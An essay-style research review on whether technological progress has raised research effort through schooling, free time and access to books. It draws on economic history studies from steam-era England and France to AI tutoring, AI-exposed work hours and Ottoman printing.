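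This matters for research effort because invention may need skills that schools don't teach. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) argues that early industrialisation depended much more on technical competence than on schooling and literacy, and traces the training of England's best mechanical craftsmen back to the medieval economy. If that is right, the decline in English schooling overstates the loss of useful skill. Some of the craftsmen's skill would also predate the new machines, so steam could not have created all of it.

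### Steam engines in France

Franck and Galor ran a similar test on France, covering a period a few decades later, and found a different effect on schooling. They used each region's distance from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, a town near the northern border, to predict where steam engines would spread. French industry first used a steam engine successfully there in 1732. They also used falls in local wheat prices as a predictor, reasoning that people had more cause to turn to industry where farming had become less profitable.

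Regions with more engines between 1839 and 1847 went on to have more teachers, a larger share of children in primary school, more apprentices and more conscripts who could read. They also spent more public money on primary schools. However, the published version of *Technology-Skill Complementarity in Early Phases of Industrialisation* (Franck and Galor, 2022) limits the gain to basic literacy and numeracy, and reports no increase in the number of pupils at middle and high schools.

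Differences between the two countries could explain the contrast. The English engines date from before 1800, when England had no state school system, and the French ones from just after the 1833 law. Growing industry could help pay for schools where towns already had some duty to provide them. In England, mills and mines hired children, and industrial towns may have grown faster than anyone built schools. Neither study tests this explanation.

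The French gains may not have lasted either. Franck and Galor, in *Flowers of evil?*, find that early industrialisation eventually made French regions poorer than they would otherwise have been. The early factories relied on unskilled labour, which left these regions with less education in the long run and less reason to adopt technologies that needed educated workers.

### New seeds in India

The case for a higher payoff to schooling is stronger in farming. When high-yield wheat and rice reached India in the 1960s, farmers had to work out which seeds to plant, how much fertiliser to use and when to water. Those who could read and calculate had a bigger advantage than when everyone farmed as their parents had.

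In *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments* (1996), Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig used surveys of Indian households to test whether technical progress increased schooling. The returns to primary schooling rose during the years of rapid progress, and rose most where farming advanced fastest. Families responded by investing more in schooling, even after the two economists accounted for changes in wealth, wages and the availability of schools. The increase was therefore not simply a result of families becoming richer. New schools also raised attendance considerably.

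But the gains went mostly to families with land. A labourer who weeds another person's field doesn't choose the seeds, and Foster and Rosenzweig had found earlier that schooling did little for the productivity of people who did only menial tasks. In a lecture in *The Pakistan Development Review*, Rosenzweig explained that landless families had reason to cut back on schooling in the early years of the Green Revolution, since there was also little work outside farming that rewarded it. The government built schools in a way that tended to help these families, but this only partly offset the incentive. So the new seeds could raise average schooling while widening the gap between rich and poor children.

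### Export factories in Mexico

In Mexico, new industry reduced schooling. Between 1986 and 2000 the country opened to trade, and the number of registered jobs in export manufacturing rose from under 900,000 to more than 2.7 million. More than 80 percent of the people in these jobs in 2000 had not finished high school.

In *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico*, Atkin (2016) compared teenagers in the same local area who turned 16 in different years. At 16, they were no longer required to attend school and could legally take a formal job. If a large factory opened that year, they could choose between staying in school and working there, a choice that people slightly older or younger did not have at the same age. To make sure that employers were not responding to the number of available school-leavers, he used only employment changes from large openings, closures,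 expansions and job cuts at single firms.

For every 25 export jobs created, one student left school after grade 9 instead of finishing grade 12. At that rate, the roughly 1.8 million export jobs added over the period would have led about 72,000 students to leave early, although the estimate comes from sudden local changes and may not hold at that scale. What these students learned at work did not make up for the wages they lost by leaving school.

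Atkin also examined which jobs drew students out of school. Students left for jobs that required no more than nine years of schooling and paid unusually well, in places where many teenagers were undecided about going on to high school. After accounting for these features, he found that export jobs were no worse for schooling than other jobs. This helps explain the mixed results elsewhere. Several studies he cites found that enrolment rose in India when call centres and other computer-based services arrived, because those jobs required relatively high skills. But girls in Bangladesh also stayed in school longer when garment factories opened, and industrialisation increased enrolment in Indonesia, so low-skill industry does not always reduce schooling as it did in Mexico.

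Age may be part of the reason. Better-paid work tempts 16-year-olds to leave school, but an eight-year-old's schooling is more likely to be affected by what the parents earn. Atkin cites research on trade reforms in which higher household income led to more schooling among younger children. The income effect could also have been important historically, since all but the poorest French parents paid school fees until 1881. But it could not have increased schooling much for most people in a Malthusian economy.

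### The American high school

The best-known account of schooling and technology in the twentieth century comes from Claudia Goldin and her fellow economist Lawrence Katz. In their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*, new technology keeps increasing employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges increase the supply. The extra pay that education brings depends on which grows faster. In a simple version of their model,

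growth in the pay ratio = (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) / σ

The pay ratio is what educated workers earn relative to others, and σ (sigma) measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. If σ is 2 and demand for educated workers grows by 3 percent a year while their supply grows by 4 percent, the pay ratio falls by half a percent a year, even though technology keeps favouring the educated.

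Technology seems to have increased education in the United States for much of the twentieth century. Electrified factories and growing offices needed people who could read manuals, keep accounts and type. At the same time, towns across the country built free high schools. Fewer than one in ten young Americans finished high school around 1910, and about half did by 1940. The supply of educated workers grew so quickly that their pay advantage shrank. It widened again after about 1980, which Goldin and Katz attribute mainly to slower growth in schooling.

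Technology helped make high school worth attending, but it doesn't explain on its own why attendance rose so much. If a rising payoff had been the only cause, the pay advantage should not have fallen while enrolment boomed. Communities must also have made schooling easier to get. Factory work even held schooling back in some places. An earlier paper by Goldin and Katz, from 1997, found that industrialisation slowed the growth of high school education in the early twentieth century. Their account is consistent with Atkin's result for Mexico. Technology can make a diploma more valuable across the country while local factories hire teenagers who might otherwise have earned one.

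### Schools as instruments of the state

Many governments built mass primary schooling before their countries had much industry. Prussia made primary education compulsory in the countryside in 1763, whereas England, far ahead in technology, trailed the rest of Europe in primary schooling. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that rulers wanted schools chiefly to teach obedience. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she argues that fear of the masses after a violent uprising united elites behind a school system that would make another uprising less likely.

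Paglayan tracked primary enrolment rates before and after civil wars, using data from 40 countries in Europe and Latin America between 1828 and 2015. In the long run, a civil war raised enrolment by 11.2 percentage points, from about 20 percent before the war. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. She finds that neither industrial goals nor a wish to appease the rebels explains this.

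Rulers' statements about schools support the same conclusion. Frederick II of Prussia worried that village children who learned too much would run off to the cities to become clerks. His advisers proposed separate rural lessons that would not help anyone get a city job, according to passages from Paglayan's later book quoted in Econlib's *Obedience School*. Enrolment in schools like these is a poor measure of research skill.

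The theory fits some countries better than others. *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review in Education Next, points out that almost all white American men could already vote when the movement for public schools began in the 1830s, and that the American Civil War did not set off the kind of school-building that followed internal conflicts elsewhere. The politics of schooling also varied. *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems* (Ansell and Lindvall, 2013) found that both left-leaning governments in democracies and right-wing ones in autocracies put schools under central control.

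The 11-point rise linked to civil war is only about a seventh of the increase from 20 percent enrolment to 100 percent, and it applies only to countries that had a civil war. The remaining six-sevenths should not all be credited to technology, because wars between countries, lesser unrest, religion and the imitation of Prussia may each explain part of it. Nobody has convincingly divided the total among these causes.

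Judging by the timing, technology probably did little to start mass primary schooling, since Prussia introduced it before industrializing, while England industrialized first. Technology probably contributed more to the later expansion of education. Paglayan accepts that industrial plans drove the expansion of primary schools in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s, where the political and technological explanations are compatible. Growing economies also gave governments more money to spend. Moreover, her theory covers only primary schools, which rulers usually meant to be the end of education for ordinary people. Secondary schools and universities, which train most modern researchers, expanded later, when employers were paying for advanced skills.

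Schooling therefore added little to η, the response of research effort to technology, before the middle of the nineteenth century, and may have reduced it in England. Its contribution since then was probably positive, but some of the rise in schooling would have happened without technological progress, so attributing all of it to technology overstates the feedback loop.

### AI and the cost of teaching

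Technology can also raise education by making good teaching cheaper. Printed textbooks presumably did so, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the schools that used them. AI tutors are easier to study because researchers can assign them to students at random.

The results on AI so far are mixed. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The evidence is growing quickly. The March edition of the review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford's AI Hub for Education, 2026), counted just 20 such studies, none of them on students in American schools. The November edition added five on those students.

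The economist David Deming is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he reviewed 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and judged 49 broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, so he looked separately at 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. One trial, in Sierra Leone, found very large gains in mathematics from a Google AI tutor compared with ordinary lessons.

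The number of positive studies shows little about the size of the effect, and summaries of this research have a poor record. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had reached favourable conclusions. The effect also seems to depend on the type of student and tool. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle schoolers a little with mathematics and another that lowered college students' grades.

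Much of the disagreement is about whether students can still do the work without AI. The OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook*, cited in *AI is in nearly every classroom*, found that students often produce better work with AI, but that the gains frequently disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access. Deming describes a Brown University course that banned AI, in which students averaged 96 percent on a take-home exam and 49 percent on the final exam after the professor moved it into the classroom.

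The time savings for teachers look more dependable. The March 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues) found that AI helped teachers plan lessons faster. But students who know that a teacher used AI can lose motivation, Meltzer reports in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (2026). Generative AI has been in classrooms too briefly for anyone to know whether the children who learn with it will stay in school longer or become better researchers.

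## Has technology given people more free time?

Free time, or leisure, is what remains after paid work, study, housework and basic needs such as sleep, although researchers disagree about where housework ends and leisure begins. Better tools let people produce the same food and clothing in fewer hours. At different times, people have used the hours saved to rest or to produce more.

### Foragers and farmers

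In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers the "original affluent society", arguing that they could meet their few wants with little work. He relied partly on fieldwork by Richard Lee, who estimated that the ǃKung people of southern Africa spent about 15 hours a week getting food. When Lee later included cooking, toolmaking and other chores, the total rose to a little over 40 hours, still less than adults in rich countries typically spend on jobs and housework combined.

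Comparing foragers in one place with farmers in another is difficult because they also differ in climate, land and customs. Mark Dyble and colleagues largely avoided this problem in 2019 by studying a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines, some of whom have taken up farm work. According to *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, foraging made up between 19.5 and 100 percent of work outside camp across the camps. Dyble and colleagues found that adults in camps with more farming and wage work spent more time working away from camp and had much less leisure, with most of the difference coming from women.

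But the Agta's leisure depends partly on other people's farming. They trade an estimated 28 percent of their foraged food by weight, usually for rice, and get about three times as many calories in return. Without neighbours who grew rice, they would presumably have to forage longer.

In 2019, Rahul Bhui, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich made a broader comparison, combining time records for 863 adults in eight small-scale societies with averages for 14 industrialised countries. Moving from subsistence to fully commercial work was associated with an increase in men's total work from about 45 to 55 hours a week, while women worked nearly 55 hours throughout. Sahlins's claim therefore holds up better for men than for women. However, the comparison concerns the sale of goods and labour rather than technology itself.

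Total hours worked also don't show how work is spread over the year. *Oil palm and gendered time use* reports interviews from West Kalimantan, Indonesia, in which villagers who worked with oil palm described constant time pressure. Villagers who practised shifting cultivation also had periods of intense labour, but a quiet period almost always followed.

Farming probably left each person with less free time, but it supported many more people, so total free time could still have grown. If a population grows eightfold and each person loses a quarter of their leisure, the society has six times as many free hours as before.

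### England's longest working years

Nobody surveyed working hours in eighteenth-century England, but witnesses in criminal trials often said under oath what they had been doing when they saw the crime. In *The Longest Years*, Voth (2001) treated these statements as random checks on what people were doing. He used records from London and the north of England, and gave more weight to hours with few witnesses because crimes do not happen evenly throughout the day.

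In the 1760 sample, 41.5 percent of witnesses had been at work. His estimates imply about 17 waking hours a day, which gives roughly 2,575 hours of work a year (0.415 × 17 × 365).

| Year | Witnesses at work | Estimated hours of work a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 41.5 percent | 2,576 |
| 1800 | 53.6 percent | 3,328 |
| 1830 | 54.1 percent | 3,356 |

The working year grew by 30 percent between 1760 and 1830, from about 50 hours a week to about 65. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is wide, from 138 to 1,422 hours a year, mostly because the 1830 sample has only 194 witnesses. The data also include far more Londoners than northerners, so farm workers are underrepresented. Sheng argues in *Did women have an industrious revolution?* that flaws in the method make at least the absolute figures unreliable. Voth is also least certain of the levels and most certain of the direction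 of change. For example, if people at work were always more likely to testify, every estimate would be too high, but the estimates would still show an increase.

Voth's estimates by sector do not fit well with the idea that factories lengthened working hours. Annual hours in trade and services rose from 2,510 in 1750 to 3,340 in 1830, while hours in manufacturing, already very long, went from 3,614 to 3,430. These estimates come from small samples and have standard errors of more than 200 hours. In London, the length of the working day barely changed between 1750 and 1800, but people worked on more days because Monday became a normal working day and many religious holidays disappeared. The historian Jan de Vries has proposed that households worked harder in this period to buy new goods, such as sugar and tea, a change he calls the "industrious revolution". If he is right, machines had at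 most an indirect role in the longer hours.

Economists who overlook these longer hours also overestimate how fast technology advanced, because they attribute the output of the extra labour to total factor productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts suggested that labour might have grown up to 0.2 percentage points a year faster than usually estimated. According to Voth, that would be enough to reduce productivity growth between 1760 and 1800 to zero.

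Schooling and free time therefore both seem to have declined in England during the decades when its inventors mechanised spinning and improved the steam engine.

### Income and substitution effects

Suppose a woman earns $800 a week by working 40 hours at $20 an hour. A new machine doubles what she produces in an hour, and her wage rises to $40. An hour off now costs her $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But she could also earn her old $800 in 20 hours, and being richer is a reason to take more time off (the income effect).

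To separate the two, imagine that a tax takes $800 a week from her, so that she again takes home $800 for 40 hours of work. Each extra hour still pays twice as much as it used to, so she might work 50 hours. If the government then drops the tax, she might use some of the money to cut her week to 36 hours. The substitution effect added 10 hours and the income effect removed 14, so the higher wage shortened her week by 4 hours overall. Someone who cared more about goods and less about leisure might have worked longer than before.

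The balance can also shift as people get richer. The numbers above come from a common model in which people need a fixed sum for necessities, here about $235 a week. In that model, doubling her wage again to $80 would shorten her work week by only 2 more hours, because she already earns far more than she needs.

### Shorter hours after 1870

Working hours in England had begun to fall by the late nineteenth century. In Bet On It's *Koyama on Working Conditions During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Mark Koyama compares Voth's figure of 3,356 hours a year for 1830 with an estimate of 2,755 by 1870. The two figures come from different methods, so the size of the drop is approximate.

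*The Times They Are Not Changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) provides the standard long-run figures on working hours. In the 12 countries that DataHub's *Working Hours* reproduces from this data, annual hours per worker roughly halved between 1870 and 2000, to between 1,340 and 1,840. The working day became shorter, and people had more days off. Our World in Data describes the typical American schedule by 1940 as eight hours a day, five days a week. Earlier, workers had one regular day off, usually Sunday. Gilmore compiled about 4,300 observations on manufacturing hours from 120 countries and territories for the OECD, and also reports a dramatic reduction in the working week among OECD members.

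The decline suggests that the income effect was stronger. Differences between countries at the start of the period also suggest this. An early version of *Working Hours of the World Unite?* found that richer countries had shorter working weeks between 1870 and 1900.

Politics also affected working hours. In the 2005 version of their study, Huberman and Minns describe how Belgium shortened its working week through a series of laws after nearly all men gained the vote in 1893. In 1870, workers in North America and Australia had shorter weeks than Europeans but fewer days off, and their hours fell more slowly afterwards. Huberman and Minns think geography helps explain this lasting difference, because an extra day of work meant less travelling for people who lived close to their jobs. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, disputes their method and uses New Zealand's history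 to argue that they undervalue government policy.

Technology made shorter working hours possible, but it doesn't explain how much of the productivity gain people took as leisure. By 2000, annual working hours still differed by as much as 500 between rich countries with access to much the same technology. Germany's longer holidays accounted for 45 percent of the gap between German and American hours.

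### Poor and rich countries today

Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos assembled comparable surveys from countries at all income levels for their 2018 paper, *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* Adults in poor countries worked about 50 percent more hours a week than adults in rich ones. This held for men and women and for every age group and education level. These hours include unpaid work on family farms but not cooking or childcare, so the gap is not purely a difference in leisure.

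Within most countries, workers with higher wages also worked fewer hours. But in the richest countries, they worked about as many hours as lower-paid workers, or more. This fits the model in which the income effect weakens once people can easily afford necessities. It also means that the next doubling of wages may not shorten the working week as much as earlier ones did.

Together with the evidence on the Agta, these results suggest that free time has not grown steadily with technology. People in poor farming countries may well have less of it than either foragers or people in rich countries, though no single study measures all three groups in the same way.

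### American leisure in the twentieth century

Hours per worker can fall while hours per person barely change, if more people take jobs. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, tried to account for everyone in the United States aged 14 and over. The average worker's week fell by almost 16 hours between 1900 and 2005, but average paid work per person fell by only 4.7 hours, mainly because so many women entered the workforce. After subtracting school, housework, commuting and a fixed 77 hours for sleep and personal care, they estimated leisure by age:

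| Age | Weekly leisure in 1900 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 49.0 hours | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 18–24 | 37.6 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| 25–54 | 32.5 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
| 55–64 | 37.4 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| 65 and over | 47.9 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Everyone 14 and over | 36.9 | 44.3 | 40.6 |

People aged 25 to 54 had no more leisure in 2005 than in 1900. Teenagers' paid work fell from 20.7 hours a week to 2.9, but their schoolwork rose from 6.3 hours to 24. People over 65 gained much more leisure. Total lifetime leisure rose by almost half between people born in 1890 and those born in 2000, but nearly all of the increase came from living longer.

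In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century productivity would be four to eight times as high and people would have so much leisure they would struggle to fill it. By 2005 American productivity was 5.6 times its 1930 level, within the range he predicted, but leisure had increased by only 3 percent.

*Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007), by contrast, found that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by 6 to 9 hours a week for American men, who did less paid work, and by 4 to 8 hours for women, who did less housework.

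The two studies' findings differ partly because they cover different people and years. Aguiar and Hurst left out retired people and anyone under 21 or over 65, adjusted for changes in age, education and family, and used diaries in which people recorded a whole day. Ramey and Francis took hours of paid work from labour-force surveys, in which people tend to report longer hours than in diaries. The findings also depend on who is counted. In a 2006 draft, Ramey and Francis included children of all ages and found no gain in leisure since 1900.

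Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as leisure. Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, found that Aguiar and Hurst had counted lunch and coffee breaks as work in the earlier surveys but almost entirely as eating in 2003, so someone whose lunch break never changed would appear to have gained leisure. Mowing the lawn had also moved from housework to leisure in the 2003 data. Three of their four leisure measures included garden work, and the broader ones included basic childcare, which Americans in a 1985 survey had rated less enjoyable than their jobs. After Ramey's adjustments, the gain shrinks to between 1 and 4 hours for men and between 3 and 5 for women.

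The corrections for meals and lawns are convincing, because a trend is unreliable if its categories change halfway through. Whether childcare should count as leisure depends on what the figures are for. Parents may enjoy it, but they can't spend that time tinkering in a workshop, so the lower figures are more relevant to research effort.

Both sides agree that the gains were very unequal. By Ramey's corrected figures, men who had not finished high school gained 7 hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, while male college graduates lost 4. In a 2008 follow-up, Aguiar and Hurst found that almost all of the average gain came before 1985, and that more educated men had less leisure afterwards. For mid-career Americans, leisure's contribution to η, the response of research effort to technology, was therefore probably close to zero. Less leisure does not necessarily mean less research, since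 employers now pay many people to do research during working hours.

### Did household appliances reduce housework?

Ramey and Francis estimate that American women aged 25 to 54 spent 50 hours a week on housework and family care in 1900 and 31 hours in 2005. The timing of this decline does not closely match the spread of time-saving household technology such as washing machines and vacuum cleaners. Women's time fell by only 8 hours between 1900 and 1960, when most homes acquired electricity, running water and refrigerators, and by another 11 hours in the 45 years after that. Men's housework rose from under 4 hours a week to 17 between 1900 and 2005. Averaged over everyone aged 14 and over, housework rose by about 2 hours a week between 1900 and 1960.

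In her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household machines saved housewives little time because families used them to reach higher standards, such as washing clothes more often, and because the machines replaced work that servants, husbands and children used to do. Ramey and Francis add that appliances made housework physically much easier even where they saved little time.

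Appliances could also save time without adding to leisure. Aguiar and Hurst show how in a simple model where people divide their time among paid work, leisure and housework, and can buy goods that replace some of the housework. The share of time that goes to housework is

h = δ / (1 + w^(σ−1))

Here w is the hourly wage, measured in the household goods it can buy, δ (delta) is how much people value meals, clean clothes and other things they produce at home, and σ (sigma) is how easily bought goods replace time. Suppose a woman has 100 hours a week to divide, δ is 0.6 and σ is 2. When w is 1, she does 30 hours of housework and 30 of paid work, and has 40 hours of leisure. If the price of household goods halves, w doubles to 2. She then does 20 hours of housework and 40 of paid work, and still has 40 hours of leisure.

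Between 1900 and 2005, American women aged 25 to 54 cut their housework by 19 hours a week and increased their paid work by 18. Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argue that appliances helped make this change possible. They probably did, but families also became smaller and women's job prospects improved, and national averages don't show how much each of the three contributed.

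### AI and the working day

The early evidence on AI points to longer hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 to compare people whose jobs involve different numbers of tasks that AI can affect. People in more exposed jobs worked longer and had less leisure, and the association was especially strong after the release of ChatGPT. They mostly gave up time with others, while their screen time fell less. Workers who move into a highly exposed job work 3.5 hours more a week, according to Emory Business (2025), a publication of Jiang's university.

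One reason Jiang and colleagues give is a substitution effect. AI makes an hour of work more productive, so workers give up more by stopping early. They also think that AI helps employers monitor staff, which makes it easier to reward or demand long hours. The increase was larger where workers had little bargaining power and, according to the paper's abstract, firms or consumers often captured the gains. These workers do not receive the extra income that would let them afford a shorter week.

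Exposure to AI is measured by occupation, so these results do not show that using AI made any particular person work longer. Demand for exposed jobs may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. The diaries also end in 2023, when AI mostly helped with parts of a job. An AI system that can do most of a job could shorten the working week if its owners share the income, or it could give people free time by putting them out of work.

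## Has technology widened access to recorded knowledge?

Technology affects access to records more directly than it affects population, schooling or free time, because paper, presses and computer networks are made to store, copy and send information. Technology has made far more recorded knowledge available, in the sense that a copy exists somewhere. Access has increased less, because a person also has to be able to get the copy, afford it and read it. Use has increased less still, because there are still only 24 hours in a day.

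*Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (Mokyr 2004) breaks the cost of access into finding out whether an answer exists, locating it, paying to get it and checking that it is correct. Most people would find it very hard to learn Schrödinger's wave equations, but an advanced physics student can look them up easily, and anyone who needs them can ask such a student. Invention may therefore depend less on how many people can access a piece of knowledge than on whether someone who could use it has access.

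### Writing, paper and movable type

People in Mesopotamia began writing on clay more than 5,000 years ago. Before that, knowledge survived only in memory and in objects, and could die with the people who held it. Writing let knowledge outlive them, but each new copy took as much work as the first. The economic historian Gregory Clark, cited by Our World in Data, estimates that a scribe could copy about 3,000 words a day, so a single Bible took 136 days.

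Paper lowered the cost of writing material. Chinese craftsmen were making it about 2,000 years ago, and the technique reached the Islamic world in the eighth century and Europe a few centuries later. Paper gradually replaced parchment, which is made from animal skin. A large Bible could require more than a hundred skins. The economist Timothy Irwin attributes a large drop in English book prices around 1350 to paper. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* describes this as plausible but uncertain, because the price series includes only 32 quotes from before 1450.

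Movable type lowered the cost of copying books. A printer arranges reusable letters into a page once and can then print hundreds of sheets from it, so nearly all the skilled labour goes into the first copy. Chinese printers had movable type by about 1040, although carved wooden blocks were better suited to a script with thousands of characters. Johannes Gutenberg combined cast metal letters, oil-based ink and a press in Germany around 1450. By the 1470s, three men could produce 300 copies of a book in three months, according to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023).

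### How many books were there?

The standard estimates come from Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*. They cover Europe without Russia and the Ottoman lands, and Tentotwo (2011), in *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, reproduces them by century:

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | |
| 7th | 11,000 | |
| 8th | 44,000 | |
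| 9th | 202,000 | |
| 10th | 136,000 | |
| 11th | 212,000 | |
| 12th | 769,000 | |
| 13th | 1.8 million | |
| 14th | 2.7 million | |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | No estimate | 217 million |
| 17th | No estimate | 532 million |
| 18th | No estimate | 984 million |

In less than 50 years, printers produced more books than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. According to the Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017), printed books outnumbered new manuscripts from 1469, and between 1470 and 1490 manuscript production in the German Empire fell to less than 30 percent of its level in the 1460s.

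Nobody counted manuscripts at the time, so the medieval figures are estimates based on the manuscripts that survive, corrected for losses. Libraries lost roughly 25 to 40 percent of their manuscripts every century. If 1,000 survive from a group copied five centuries ago, the original number was about 4,200 at a loss of 25 percent a century, or about 12,900 at 40 percent. AI Impacts considers the manuscript estimates very fragile because they depend so heavily on such corrections. The growth from thousands to millions is much larger than any plausible error, but a dip such as the one in the tenth century may not be real.

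To estimate the number of printed books, Buringh and Van Zanden counted editions in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed number of copies per edition, which rose from 100 in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. The early figures look reasonable, because a list by the first printers in Italy, described by Bibliopolis, shows that they usually made 275 to 300 copies per edition between 1465 and 1471. The later figures are probably too low, since some prayer books and school books ran to more than 100,000 copies. The method also misses editions that have disappeared entirely.

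Book production was growing long before Gutenberg. AI Impacts calculates that it doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards, or about 0.7 and 1.6 percent growth a year. The number of monasteries and universities and the size of towns together account for almost 60 percent of the variation in medieval production per person. Most of the medieval growth therefore probably came from more demand for books rather than better ways of making them.

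Even the eighteenth-century total is small by modern standards. It averages about 10 million books a year for a region of very roughly 100 million people, or one book a year for every ten people.

### What happened to book prices?

In 1468 the Italian bishop Giovanni Andrea Bussi wrote to the pope that book prices had fallen by 80 percent and that even the poor could now own books (quoted in History of Information's *Printing Decreased the Costs of Books by 80%*). Bussi was chief editor for the printers who published the letter, so his claim was partly advertising, but modern estimates for the following century are close to his figure.

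Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for LSE Business Review, found that book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a hundred years after Gutenberg. Some of that came from plainer books. Adjusted for content, illustrations and format, prices fell by 1.7 percent a year, or 82 percent over a century. Dutch book prices, adjusted for inflation, fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550. In England, Clark found that the number of books a building worker's wage would buy rose twentyfold over the first 200 years of printing.

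Some estimates are much larger. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins to print 1,025 copies of a work. A scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy, which makes printing 341 times cheaper per copy. This figure holds only if all 1,025 copies sold. If only 100 had sold, printing would have been 33 times cheaper per copy sold. Printers who misjudged demand could easily lose money, and prices reflected that risk as well as the cost of labour.

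Prices also depended on competition. Books were expensive to move between cities, and many cities had a single printer. Dittmar and Seabold found that prices in a city fell by 25 percent when one more firm entered its market.

Cheaper books gave people more reason to learn to read, and more readers made larger print runs possible. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and Buringh and Van Zanden's literacy figures can't be used to settle the question. They are calculated from book purchases, so using them to show that books spread literacy would be circular. According to Baselight's *Charting The “Rise Of The West”*, Buringh and Van Zanden assumed a price elasticity of demand of 1.4, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises purchases by about 1.4 percent. On that assumption, a fivefold fall in price makes each reader buy about 9.5 times as many books. If total purchases per person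 rose 19-fold, the estimate would be that literacy had doubled.

### Why did the Ottomans print so late?

The Ottoman Empire is the best-known case of a society that had access to printing but mostly did not use it. Jewish refugees from Spain printed a book in Istanbul in December 1493, and Armenian printers followed in the 1560s. Palabıyık Pektaş's *The beginnings of printing in the Ottoman capital* also describes a Greek press that the monk Nikodemos Metaxas brought from England. But the first press to print Turkish in Arabic script for the Muslim majority opened only in 1727, more than 230 years after the first Hebrew press.

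The traditional explanation is that Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in 1485 and his son renewed the ban in 1515, with a threat of death. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) accept that nobody has produced the edict, but think that some severe restriction existed. In their account, religious scholars taught by word of mouth and told people that the sultan had a right to their taxes. Printing would have weakened the scholars' influence by letting people learn without them.

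In their model, the sultan's revenue is proportional to

θ · e^(γθ)

where θ (theta) is how productively people use the technology, with 1 meaning not at all, and γ (gamma) is its effect on the sultan's legitimacy. Suppose unrestricted printing would raise output by half, so θ could reach 1.5. If γ is above −0.67, the extra output outweighs any loss of legitimacy and the sultan does best to allow everything. If γ is below −1, a complete ban brings in the most revenue. In between he allows some uses and stops there. At a γ of −0.8, for example, he holds θ at 1.25.

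The model fits several facts. The Ottomans quickly adopted gunpowder weapons, which strengthened the sultan. Jews and Christians, whose loyalty didn't depend on Muslim scholars, could print in their own alphabets. European rulers had other sources of legitimacy by 1450, so they had less to fear from printing. But the model only explains why a ruler would want a ban, and isn't evidence that there was one.

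The historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the story of the Ottoman ban on printing to its sources and concluded that there never was one. According to Blair and Zeghal (2025), in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*, she found that a single European traveller had reported it. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she adds that even scholars who doubt the ban keep asking why the Ottomans did not print, as if every society should have followed Europe. Coşgel and his co-authors point out that the decree of 1727 describes printing as something that will "not again be hidden". This sounds like the end of a restriction, but it could also just be the flowery language of a decree granting a favour.

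Weak demand may also explain why printing spread slowly in the Ottoman Empire. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, recounts that İbrahim Müteferrika, who ran the 1727 press, had the sultan's support but produced only seventeen books before it closed in 1742. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, finds that printing began in earnest in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire only in the nineteenth century. If an official ban had been holding back strong demand, one would expect more printing once the ban was gone. This evidence is limited, though, because the authorities did not let Müteferrika print works on Islamic law or theology. Religious books dominated early printing in Europe, so they would probably have been his best market.

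Arabic script was a further obstacle. Its letters join and change shape with their position, so a printer needs many more pieces of type and more skill to place them. Italian printers had managed it by 1514, so it was possible but expensive. Blair and Zeghal describe how commercial printers in nineteenth-century Cairo favoured lithography, which transfers a whole handwritten page from a stone. Lithography was cheaper than type, and the printed pages looked like a manuscript.

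Scribes and religious scholars are often blamed too. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that scholars corrected the proofs of the first printed books, and that chief judges helped revive the press after Müteferrika's death in 1747. This is good evidence about the eighteenth century, but attitudes could have been different in 1500.

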